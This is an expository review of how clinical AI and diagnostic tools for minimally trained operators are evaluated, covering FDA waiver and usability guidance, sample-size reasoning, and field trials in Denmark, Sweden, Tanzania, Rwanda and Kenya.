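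A simple test, in the FDA's description, has features such as these:

- It works on an untreated sample, such as a drop of blood from a finger or a nasal swab.
- The operator does nothing during the analysis and does not have to calibrate, calculate or interpret anything.
- The result is easy to read, such as "positive", a number or a clear line.
- Troubleshooting takes no specialised training.
- The quick instructions require no more than a seventh-grade reading level, roughly that of a 12- or 13-year-old in the US.

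A test is not simple if the operator has to judge whether the sample is fit to use, for example by noticing that blood cells have burst. The same reasoning applies to a heart scan if the nurse has to decide whether the picture is good enough.

The quick instructions should normally fit on a page or two, preferably laminated and attached to the device. They should include pictures where possible and explain what to do if the test gives no valid result. People can still misunderstand a result when the instructions are written at a low reading level, so the FDA also recommends a questionnaire after the accuracy study that asks operators to identify examples of positive, negative and invalid results. A chatbot developer could similarly show people an answer and ask what they would do next.

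### Flex studies and fail-safe mechanisms

The manufacturer starts with a risk analysis, which lists everything that could produce a wrong result. The FDA's examples include applying too little of the sample, reading the result at the wrong time, colour blindness, a power cut, direct sunlight and dropping the device. The analysis should consider users with different levels of skill.

In a flex study, the manufacturer then tests the device under increasingly extreme conditions to find when results go wrong. In the FDA's example, the instructions call for three drops of a liquid, and the manufacturer tries one to six. Two to five drops give correct results, while one and six do not. Another example is a kit that users should store at 2–4°C. The manufacturer stores it at temperatures from 0 to 37°C and finds that it fails if it freezes or spends more than three days at 25°C.

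These limits show which mistakes the device must catch. A fail-safe mechanism either stops the device from giving a result when conditions are unsuitable or prevents the mistake, as when a guide channel keeps a test strip from being inserted the wrong way. A failure alert only warns the operator, who must then respond. The manufacturer should then repeat the bad conditions, such as one drop or six, to confirm that the safeguard works.

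The FDA recommends fail-safe mechanisms wherever technically practicable and failure alerts for the remaining risks. An untrained operator may miss an alert or not know how to respond, but she can't report a result the device withheld. A defibrillator's locked shock button follows the same principle.

Training should not be the only protection against an error. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors (how people interact with devices) ranks design changes first, protective features such as alarms second, and instructions and training last. People forget their training, and they may not have the manual with them when something goes wrong.

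Some safeguards, such as the green light on an ultrasound device, check less than they appear to. Many test strips have a control line that appears when enough liquid has reached it, but the chemicals may still have spoiled. The FDA warns that built-in checks like this one are generally not enough by themselves, and recommends that operators also test samples with known results from time to time.

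### Accuracy studies with untrained operators

Section V of the waiver guidance covers how accurate a test is when its intended users run it, and offers four study designs.

| Option | What the study compares | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same test run by untrained and trained operators | Most tests, if earlier studies have established their accuracy in trained hands |
| 2 | The same comparison, analysed with methods for comparing old and new versions of a test | Tests that produce a number |
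| 3 | No direct comparison; flex studies and usability tests instead | Tests with very simple sample handling, and some changes to a test that already has a waiver |
| 4 | The new test run by untrained operators and an established method run by trained ones | Tests that need evidence of accuracy and ease of use together |

The study should include at least three sites like those where people will use the test, with one to three untrained operators at each and at least nine overall. The operators should already work at the site and run the tests during their normal day, while also looking after patients. The FDA encourages manufacturers to enrol the least-trained people who might realistically use the device.

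Operators in the test get only the instructions that will come with the product. Nobody may coach them, and they may not watch one another or discuss the test. They can phone a helpline if buyers will have one too. The manufacturer should also describe the staff at each site who were available but did not take part, because this makes it harder to hide the selection of the most capable people.

The Tunisian study measured accuracy only with the nurses who had reached its standard. That is reasonable if every nurse who later uses the device has to pass the same test. If a clinic buys the device and skips the test, its results could be worse than the study's.

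Patients should enrol one after another, usually over a month, so that staff cannot choose the easy cases. Some samples should be near the cut-off between positive and negative, where small mistakes are most likely to change the result. If real samples of some kinds are scarce, the manufacturer can add stored or artificial ones, generally up to a third of the total.

### What carries over to imaging software and chatbots

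Most of this study design would suit imaging software. A manufacturer could test a heart-scanning tool with the least-trained nurses at several clinics, during ordinary work and with only the training it plans to provide. Researchers could also run flex studies, in which they tilt the probe by known angles or scan the wrong organ, note when the answer becomes wrong, and check whether the tool stops giving answers before that point. For a retinal camera, they could vary the lighting. The Thai clinics might then have known in advance that photographs taken in bright rooms would often fail.

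The definition of "simple" is harder to apply. Ultrasound depends so much on technique that it would probably not meet it, however accurate the software. A laboratory can also split one blood sample between two operators, but comparing two people's scans means scanning the patient twice. An artificial heart with a known defect could serve as a control sample for the probe and software, but it would not show how well a nurse scans real patients.

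Chatbots fit this approach less well, because users can type anything and have to interpret the reply. A developer could still run a kind of flex study by removing one symptom at a time from a full description and checking whether the chatbot asks about it or gives unsafe advice. This would show which omissions are dangerous, such as leaving out that a headache came on suddenly, but not how often people make them. Simulated users have so far been a poor guide to what real users do.

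### Usability tests and their limits

A usability test checks whether people can operate a device without serious mistakes. It focuses on critical tasks. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) defines these as tasks that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. For a heart-scanning tool, they might include entering the right patient's details and referring the patient after an abnormal result. For a chatbot, they would include recognising that the answer means "go to hospital now".

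The FDA wants the test to resemble real use. Participants should work with the final version of the device, without interruption and without describing their thoughts aloud. If most buyers will get no training, participants should get none. If buyers will be trained, some time should pass between the training and the test, because people forget. Participants testing a defibrillator meant for the public should get only one attempt, since a bystander in an emergency won't get to practice.

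If participants make errors on critical tasks and the manufacturer responds with clearer instructions or more training, it has to show with new data that the change reduces the risk.

The FDA generally recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so testing a device for both nurses and patients would need at least 30. If a share $q$ of users make a particular error, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is $1-(1-q)^{15}$.

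| Share of users who make the error | Chance of seeing it among 15 people |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

Fifteen people are enough to reveal most common errors. In the defibrillator simulation with 90 lay users, 12% did not connect the cable. A test with 15 people would have had an 85% chance of including at least one such user, but could not have estimated that rate with any precision. Even if none of the 15 makes an error, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

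The FDA uses a qualitative standard, looking for the causes of errors that could do serious harm and that a better design could prevent. According to National Academies slides on the choice of 15 participants, a study with the statistical power of a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands. The slides suggest that testing 45 to 90 people and interviewing them in detail has a decent chance of revealing critical errors. If none of 90 people makes a given error, its true rate is probably below about 3%. Outsourced Pharma (2019) reports that people still debate whether companies' current usability tests find only the most frequent errors.

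If participants make no errors in a usability test, the tool should go on to an accuracy study, because the software could still give them a wrong diagnosis when they carry out every step correctly.

### How many patients an accuracy study needs

Suppose a tool misses none of the $n$ sick patients in a study. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of that result is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of $m$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

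$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small $m$ the logarithm of $1-m$ is about $-m$. To show that a tool misses fewer than 1% of sick patients, a study has to test it on about 300 of them without a miss. If 2% of people have the disease, finding that many patients requires screening about 15,000 people.

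| Miss rate to rule out | Sick patients needed, with no misses | People screened at 2% prevalence | People screened at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 5% | 60 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 | 1,500 |

These are minimum numbers. If the tool misses one patient, the study needs about 475 sick patients to rule out a 1% miss rate, and if it misses two, the study needs about 630. A tool that misses 0.5% of sick patients has only a 22% chance of missing none in a group of 300. If a tool misses 5%, no study, however large, should show that it misses less than 1%. The eye-screening system in the 2018 trial missed 25 of 198 people with disease, so 1% would be the wrong target for many useful tools.

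The rule also shows that a sensitivity of 100% in a small study is weak evidence. Wadie gives three studies with perfect sensitivity as leading examples of what nonspecialists can do after an hour's training or less. On the review's figures, the two studies of blood clots in the leg included six and about five sick patients, and the study of breast lumps included about two. The true sensitivities could be as low as 61%, 55% and 22%.

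The review's table gives a plausible range of 99.1% to 100% for the study with about five clots. A range that narrow would require hundreds of sick patients, so it is either a mistake or based on a count of something other than patients.

A cheaper way to find 300 sick patients is to recruit people already diagnosed at a specialist clinic. But their disease tends to be more advanced than that of sick people in a screening programme, so it is easier to detect. A study could recruit some patients this way to learn whether the tool is worth a larger trial, as long as it reports their results separately.

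### What to compare the tool with

Comparing a tool's answers with the reference standard shows only whether they are right. A study also needs a comparator to show whether the tool is better than what patients would otherwise get. Eight of the 20 studies in Wadie's review compared the AI only with the reference standard. Five compared it with specialists, three with nonspecialist doctors or nurses, two with standard care and two with expert panels.

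Comparing a tool with a specialist shows what a clinic would lose or gain by replacing the specialist with the tool. Where there is no specialist, usual care is the better comparison, because a tool could be worse than a cardiologist and still much better than a nurse's unaided guess. Some communities have no screening, but people there may still travel to a doctor once they feel ill enough. A false all-clear could delay that trip, so a study that compares the tool with no screening still has to count the harm from false reassurance.

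The choice can greatly change the result. In a Chinese study in the review, software that read chest X-rays found 70 of 76 people with tuberculosis, while local radiologists found 25. The software also raised 198 false alarms, while the radiologists raised 25. In Zambia, different software found 167 of 192 cases, while ten experienced radiologists found about 146 on average. The software raised 490 false alarms, and the average radiologist raised about 294. Each extra case the software found came with about four extra false alarms in China and nine in Zambia.

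Wadie's table lists both comparisons as superior sensitivity for the AI. But any tool can beat a human reader's sensitivity with a low enough threshold, so a fair comparison must also count false alarms. The software also had far more room to improve on the Chinese radiologists, who missed two-thirds of the cases.

The first design in the waiver guidance compares untrained with trained operators of the same device. This shows how much accuracy is lost without training, but not how accurate the device is. If the software cannot recognise a disease, both groups will miss it and their results will still agree. A companion document, FDA's *Recommendations for Dual 510(k) and CLIA Waiver by Application Studies* (2020), similarly states that comparing a new test with an established method shows how accurate the new test is only if the established method is of high quality. Comparison with a weaker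 method may show only how the two compare.

Overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people are sick. Trained operators classify everyone correctly, while an untrained operator misses 10 of the sick people but gets everyone else right. Their results still agree for 99% of people. A study therefore needs to report agreement separately for sick and healthy people.

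### Differences between operators and patients

The 3/n rule treats each patient as a separate test, but patients whom the same nurse scans share her habits. If $m$ is now the number of patients per operator and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same operator, then $n$ patients are worth only about

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 300 sick patients, nine operators and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is about 115. If no sick patients are missed, the upper limit on the miss rate is then about 2.6% instead of 1%.

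Adding more patients to a study does not make up for having too few operators. If all nine operators in a study perform well, up to 28% of future operators could still perform badly, by the same calculation that gives 3/n. The minimum of nine may be enough for a test that needs three drops of liquid, but it seems low for ultrasound, where skill varies much more.

*Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1998 (CLIA) Waiver Applications Final Guidances* (Tobin, 2020) recommends repeating tests across different operators, sites and days, with the same number of untrained operators at each site. Researchers can then estimate how much of the variation in results comes from each of these factors. For ultrasound, several novices could scan the same patients. If the tool labels a heart normal after one nurse's scan and abnormal after another's an hour later, the difference probably comes from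 the scanning.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with unreadable cases. The FDA asks manufacturers to report, for each operator, how many results were invalid at first, how many tests the operator repeated and how many results stayed invalid. Manufacturers then leave the invalid results out of the accuracy figures and explain why the share of invalid results is acceptable. This is reasonable if readers see both the accuracy figures and the share of invalid results, because where patients with unreadable results are sent affects how many cases a programme finds. Six of the 20 studies in Wadie's review had high exclusion rates, and some left out more than a fifth of their patients.

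A study needs many patients from each subgroup to measure how reliable a tool is for that subgroup. If a tenth of patients have severe obesity, a study that screens 15,000 people at 2% prevalence will include only about 30 sick patients from that group. Even if the tool misses none of them, its true miss rate in the group could be as high as 10%. A manufacturer that expects problems in a particular group, such as larger people having heart scans, should recruit extra patients from it.

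The review also found that median sensitivity was lower in poorer countries (88%) than in high-income countries (95.2%). These figures come from different tools and diseases, so they don't show that a given tool performs worse in a poorer country. None of the 20 studies tested the same system in both rich and poor settings.

### Retesting after an update

A manufacturer that changes a model after the study that supported it may have to repeat the usability test, depending on what changed. Fiala and Maiorana, who work at the FDA, give the example of software that detects growths in the digestive tract. If an update changes the detection algorithm but not the screen, the instructions, the users or the setting, the manufacturer does not need to submit new usability data. A device with a new touch screen that affects critical tasks may well need a new test.

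This makes sense for mistakes in operating a device, because users will press the same buttons as before. It doesn't cover accuracy, which the new algorithm could easily change. It may also miss a change in how much users rely on the device. If the update doubles the number of false alarms, users may start to ignore the alarms even though the screen looks the same.

For many imaging tools, researchers can retest accuracy after an update without collecting new images if they kept the ones that untrained operators collected in the original study. They run the new version on those images and compare individual cases as well as totals. If the old version missed 15 of 300 sick patients and the new one misses 12, the update might have corrected three misses and changed nothing else, or it might have corrected 12 and introduced nine new ones. If all nine came from the same clinic, the update could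 make that clinic's patients worse off even though the tool missed fewer patients overall.

If an update changes how the tool guides nurses, they have to scan patients again to test it. Stored images are not enough, because nurses might collect different images with the new guidance.

Almost every chatbot update needs testing in new conversations with real people. Researchers can't replay an old conversation with the new model, because the user's second message was a response to the old model's first answer. If about half of users choose the right action, a study with roughly 400 people per version would have about an 80% chance of detecting a change of 10 percentage points.

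## Trials in emergency services and frontline clinics

A tool that does well in accuracy and usability tests may still change little when people use it at work. Researchers have tested decision aids in emergency call centres, emergency departments and primary care clinics. Nearly all the users were trained health workers who had some way to check the advice, so these trials are better evidence of whether people follow a tool's advice than of what happens when they cannot judge that advice.

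### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

In a cardiac arrest, a bystander needs to start chest compressions within minutes. An emergency dispatcher can explain how, but only after recognising the arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen. The model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second, and an alert could appear on the dispatcher's screen when the probability passed a threshold.

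The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in handling calls. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the tool did not explain its predictions. A dispatcher could still check an alert by asking the caller whether the patient was awake and breathing normally.

The model processed 169,049 calls over 16 months, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest. It detected 85.0% of the arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Whenever the model suspected an arrest, the researchers showed or hid the alert at random. They analysed the 654 eligible calls in which a national registry confirmed the arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests when they saw the alert (296 of 318) and 90.5% when they did not (304 of 336), a difference that could be due to chance. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest,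 with or without the alert.

The design left little room for improvement. The researchers randomized only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognized 90.5% of the cardiac arrests in those calls unaided. Following every alert would therefore have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference Blomberg and colleagues had used to plan the trial's size. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the alerts may have helped somewhat.

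Still, the dispatchers hardly seem to have reacted to the alerts. On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. In 22 calls they never recognised the arrest, despite a correct alert on the screen.

In the group where dispatchers saw alerts, 82% of the alerts did not concern a confirmed cardiac arrest, which may explain why dispatchers ignored them. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that following every alert in both groups would have identified 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest identified, which might have been worthwhile if the city had enough ambulances to spare. The researchers had given dispatchers a protocol for responding to alerts but let them ignore it, and later wrote that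 they should have provided more education.

The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may also have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them. The model did not process a quarter of all incoming calls because its servers were too small. Dispatchers could not tell when it was off, so the absence of an alert could mean that the model had detected nothing or that it had not analyzed the call.

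### Triage by dispatchers, paramedics and emergency departments

Few randomized trials in dispatch have followed. Of the five studies that the review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* classed as dispatch support, only one was a randomized trial. That trial appears to be the Swedish one that Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. It included adults whom dispatch nurses had assessed as needing a low-priority ambulance at times when there were more patients than ambulances. The researchers randomly assigned patients to usual prioritization or prioritization aided by a model's risk scores.

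A risk score suits this decision better than an alarm because the nurse has to choose a patient, and the score helps her compare them. The trial's main outcome was which patient got the first available ambulance. A better choice would be useful, but it would not show that patients recovered better.

There is little evidence from ambulances. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, another review, found that studies of AI at the scene most commonly report a model's accuracy, which is the weakest form of evidence. *Which elements of hospital-based clinical decision support tools* discusses a randomized trial of a simpler aid, meant to help paramedics refer older people to a community team instead of an emergency department after a fall. The paramedics tended to use it to justify what they already did. *Experiences from a cluster-randomized trial (ParaNASPP)* (Guterud,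 Hardeland and colleagues, 2024) describes a Norwegian trial in which paramedics received both stroke education and an app for scoring stroke symptoms, so the trial cannot show how much the app contributed.

More trials have taken place in emergency departments. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care* lists a 2025 review by Yi and colleagues that found seven prospective studies of AI triage, five of them randomized.

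*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a very large benefit. The study randomly assigned 18,000 adults at an Istanbul hospital to AI-supported triage or one of two standard scales. Compared with one of those scales, the Manchester Triage System, the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI, and the complication rate was 4.42% rather than 10.25%.

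Other hospitals should not expect similar results until someone repeats the study. It has a single author and took place in one department, and triage mainly changes the order in which staff see patients. If the odds ratio is a simple comparison between groups of 6,000, its narrow margin of error also implies that about 370 patients in the Manchester group, or roughly 6%, died in the department. That rate is exceptionally high for a department that treats all kinds of emergencies.

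### Sick children in Tanzania and Rwanda

Nurses and clinical officers, who have two or three years of clinical training, treat most sick children in Tanzanian primary care. They prescribe antibiotics to more than half of these children, usually without good reason, which contributes to antibiotic resistance.

ePOCT+ is a tablet program meant to reduce this. It applies fixed clinical rules written by experts, not machine learning. The program prompts the user to look for particular symptoms and signs, calls for tests such as oxygen saturation or C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation in the blood), and then proposes a diagnosis and treatment. Users can override it. They can also examine the child and see the test results themselves, so they have much more to go on than a novice looking at a heart scan.

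Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomly assigned 40 Tanzanian health facilities to use the algorithm, ePOCT+, or provide usual care. The trial included 44,306 consultations with children under 15. Children received antibiotics in 23.2% of first visits managed with ePOCT+, compared with 70.1% in usual care. About a week later, 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% in the usual care group had not improved or had been admitted to hospital unexpectedly. The trial could not rule out a small increase in these outcomes with ePOCT+, but an increase of more than about 4 per 1,000 children is unlikely.

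Clinicians completed 76.2% of consultations with ePOCT+, and the 23.2% antibiotic prescribing rate covers only those consultations. Even if all the other children had received antibiotics, prescribing would still have been 34 percentage points lower than in usual care.

Independent observation supports this. In *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, an observer sat in on consultations at 18 facilities. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* reports that 37.3% of children received antibiotics at facilities with ePOCT+, compared with 76.4% at the others. The observed 37.3% is plausible, since the expected rate would be about 34% if clinicians used the tool for three-quarters of children and prescribed as usual for the rest. Prescribing was appropriate in 81.9% of consultations with ePOCT+ available and 51.4% without.

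The observers also found that clinicians assessed, on average, only 46% of 14 important symptoms and signs at facilities with ePOCT+ and 26% at the others. A program can require an answer about a child's breathing, but it can't verify whether the clinician counted the breaths or guessed, so its input may be unreliable.

Supervision may also have contributed to the results. The ePOCT+ facilities received new tests, visits from the research team every two or three months, and messages several times a month, including comparisons with other facilities. Tan and colleagues note that similar programs in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso and South Africa reduced antibiotic use less or not at all. They suggest that the algorithm, tests, mentorship and local diseases could all explain the difference.

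*A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* reports a trial of an earlier version of ePOCT+ with 3,739 feverish children in Dar es Salaam. The earlier version led to 43% fewer clinical failures than an older algorithm and cut antibiotic prescriptions from 30% to 11%. That trial took place under more controlled conditions. In ordinary facilities, ePOCT+ also spared many children antibiotics, but they recovered only about as well as other children.

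Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, tested ePOCT+ with nurses at 32 Rwandan health centres. Both the intervention and comparison centres received two days of refresher training, and the nurses using the tool had one more day of training on it. They used it in about 70% of consultations. Antibiotics were prescribed in 24.5% of consultations with the tool and 70.5% of consultations in centres without it, and recovery was similar.

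However, children at the ePOCT+ centres were about twice as likely to be admitted to hospital, and some were admitted without a referral from the nurse. Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that these children were sicker to begin with, because admissions did not rise when the comparison centres later adopted the tool. This explanation is reasonable, but they could not confirm it because they had not assigned the centres at random. The randomized Tanzanian trial is more reassuring, because unreferred admissions were 0.4% in both groups.

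After statistical adjustment, the risk of referral roughly doubled with ePOCT+ in both countries. Some increase is expected from a tool used to measure oxygen and detect severe illness. The extra referrals could still overload a small hospital, and the Tanzanian data are too sparse to show whether they were useful. Only about one in six of the children referred with ePOCT+ ended up in hospital.

### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

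Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients with all kinds of complaints are seen by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes to GPT-4o, a general language model, which checks them for mistakes. The officer sees a green tick if it finds none, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. She has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

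*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In the first version, officers had to click a button for advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct feedback. The new version runs automatically when an officer finishes part of the record. Penda had considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it. Late in the process, Penda added the green tick because officers kept waiting in case an alert was coming.

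In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics and ran it silently for the others, so researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. At first the alerts made little difference, and in both groups 35–40% of visits ended with a serious concern unresolved.

Penda then made the tool faster, sent colleagues to coach officers, and showed each officer how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with her peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Officers with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from the alerts. Treatment errors were 4% less common than in the comparison group during the first month and 13% less common afterwards. Because the technical fixes and the coaching overlapped, the study cannot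 show which mattered more.

Independent physicians determined those error rates by reviewing 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Diagnostic errors were 16% lower with the tool in the main period. Treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%, so they remained common.

The physicians judged written records, which may have exaggerated the benefit. AI Consult prompted officers to write longer notes, and a well-documented visit can look better than an equally good visit with sparse notes. The physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. In follow-up calls, which only 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

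The reviewers found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green tick and 46.2% of those that ended red. For treatment errors, the figures were 34% and 68%. The colours therefore help identify visits with errors, but an officer who stopped checking when she saw green would still miss many.

Clinicians also need to see an alert for it to help. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably. The safety reports identified no case in which the tool's advice itself caused harm.

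### The randomized follow-up at Penda

A trial with better follow-up might have found a larger effect on patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them after 3 and 14 days. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered from a missed diagnosis.

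Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but this could be due to chance. Adjustment may have reversed the direction because patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. If treatment fails more often there, regardless of who provides it, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is.

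The adjusted figures are consistent with anything from AI Consult preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to it causing one extra. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was an optimistically large effect. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

Earlier use of the tool may also have narrowed the difference between the groups. The earlier rollout ended on 18 April 2025 and the trial began on 22 April, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent ten weeks with the tool. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, as Korom and colleagues suggest, they would have carried that skill into the trial.

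As in the earlier study, experts rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher when officers had the tool. The tool did not measurably change how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient, more than the 4-cent cost of running the model, but the researchers did not plan that comparison in advance.

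In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The trained officers who received the advice followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

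These officers had the training to check the advice, but they still disregarded much of the good advice. Some may have had practical reasons that were not in the notes. In the earlier survey, officers asked for advice that considered which drugs were available locally. Agweyu and colleagues also introduced no extra incentives to follow the tool, whereas in the rollout, unresolved alerts fell only after Penda began coaching people.

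### Trained clinicians and lay health workers

| | Users | How they could check | How often they used or followed the tool | Did patients do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and colleagues | Nurses and paramedics | Question the caller | Little sign that alerts changed their response | The trial measured recognition, not survival |
| Tan and colleagues | Mainly clinical officers and nurses | Examine the child, see test results | Used it in 76% of consultations | Recovery similar, far fewer antibiotics |
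| Kulinkina and colleagues | Nurses | Examine the child, see test results | Used it in about 70% of consultations | Recovery similar, far fewer antibiotics |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinical officers | Own knowledge and examination | Left 20% of visits with a red alert unresolved after coaching | No clear difference |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinical officers | Own knowledge and examination | Fully followed 19.5% of the red alerts reviewed | No clear difference |

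None of these users was in the position of a nurse who cannot read the heart scan she has just made. In the closest trial, lay community health workers in Lesotho led care for people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, using decision support on a mobile device (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues, 2026, *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension*).

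Lay health workers can learn to check some things, such as a blood pressure reading against a limit on a card, but not whether a particular drug is safe for a particular patient. A trial of lay-led care tests the workers, the visits and the software together, so it can show whether the combination helps patients but not whether the workers would notice if the software gave wrong advice.

Research on language models for such workers is at an earlier stage. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record consultations between community health workers and patients in Rwanda and assess how useful a model might be. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) compares Nigerian health workers' answers with and without ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations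 old. Both are observational studies of advice rather than trials of patient outcomes.

That leaves one randomized trial with lay users, four with trained clinicians, and the non-randomized Rwandan study. The trials with clinicians are poor evidence of how lay users would behave. Clinicians often ignored good advice, perhaps because they trusted their own judgement more. People without that confidence might follow a tool more closely, even when it is wrong.

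Penda's coaching would also carry more risk with lay users. Pressing officers to resolve their red alerts makes sense when most of the advice is good and they can still recognise a dangerous suggestion. A lay worker under the same pressure would probably follow the 4% of advice that is unsafe as readily as the rest.

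## Regulation and monitoring after release

A lay health worker who cannot recognise unsafe advice depends on others to keep bad tools off the market and to notice when a good one starts to fail. Regulators have much of this responsibility. In the United States, whether they examine software at all can depend on whether its user can check its outputs.

### Independent review in US law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which takes it out of the FDA's device regulation. The nonbinding guidance in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

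1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a blood pressure reading or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

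Software that reads heart scans, chest X-rays or photographs of the retina is a device no matter who uses it, because it analyses images. A defibrillator is also a device, because it analyses an electrical signal. The independent-review criterion matters mainly for software that works from text and numbers, such as a program that suggests treatments from a patient's record.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, includes these examples:

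| What the software does | Exempt? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from named guidelines and shows how the patient matches them | Yes | The professional can review the basis |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without adequately disclosing its inputs | No | The professional cannot review the basis |
| Raises an alarm for possible stroke or sepsis | No | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
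| Calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose | No | The user is a patient, and the decision is urgent |
| Highlights abnormalities in a medical image | No | It analyses an image |

The mammogram example shows how much disclosure the FDA expects. The developers trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its label states who should use it and for which patients. The software still counts as a device because the professional can't see which information it took from the record, how the developers separated training and test data, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

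This kind of disclosure helps a doctor judge whether a tool suits her patients. It helps less with recognising a particular wrong output, because a tool with good average results in validation can still be wrong about the patient in front of her. The criterion also depends on what the maker intends and provides, so software can meet it even if busy doctors never open the explanation.

The legal distinction also depends more on licences than on skill. The FDA counts anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide health care as a professional, including registered and practical nurses. This definition includes a nurse who has never treated kidney failure but excludes a retired kidney specialist whose licence has lapsed. However, the FDA's examples assume that users have enough time and training to understand the basis of a recommendation, which a maker would struggle to claim for a tool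 aimed at novices.

### Urgent decisions, single answers and patients

The FDA issued a revised version of the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected one on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved its limit on time-critical software from the criterion about supporting a professional to the one about independent review. The practical effect is the same, but the new position makes more sense because a doctor who could check a recommendation in an hour may not be able to check it in a minute. The FDA also says that urgency increases automation bias.

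The guidance does not define "time-critical", so makers have to work from examples. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems can escape enforcement, but it remains under FDA oversight if it predicts problems in the next 24 hours. Software that chooses between conservative care and a surgical referral can escape enforcement for chronic back pain, but not for pain from a recent injury that may need immediate treatment.

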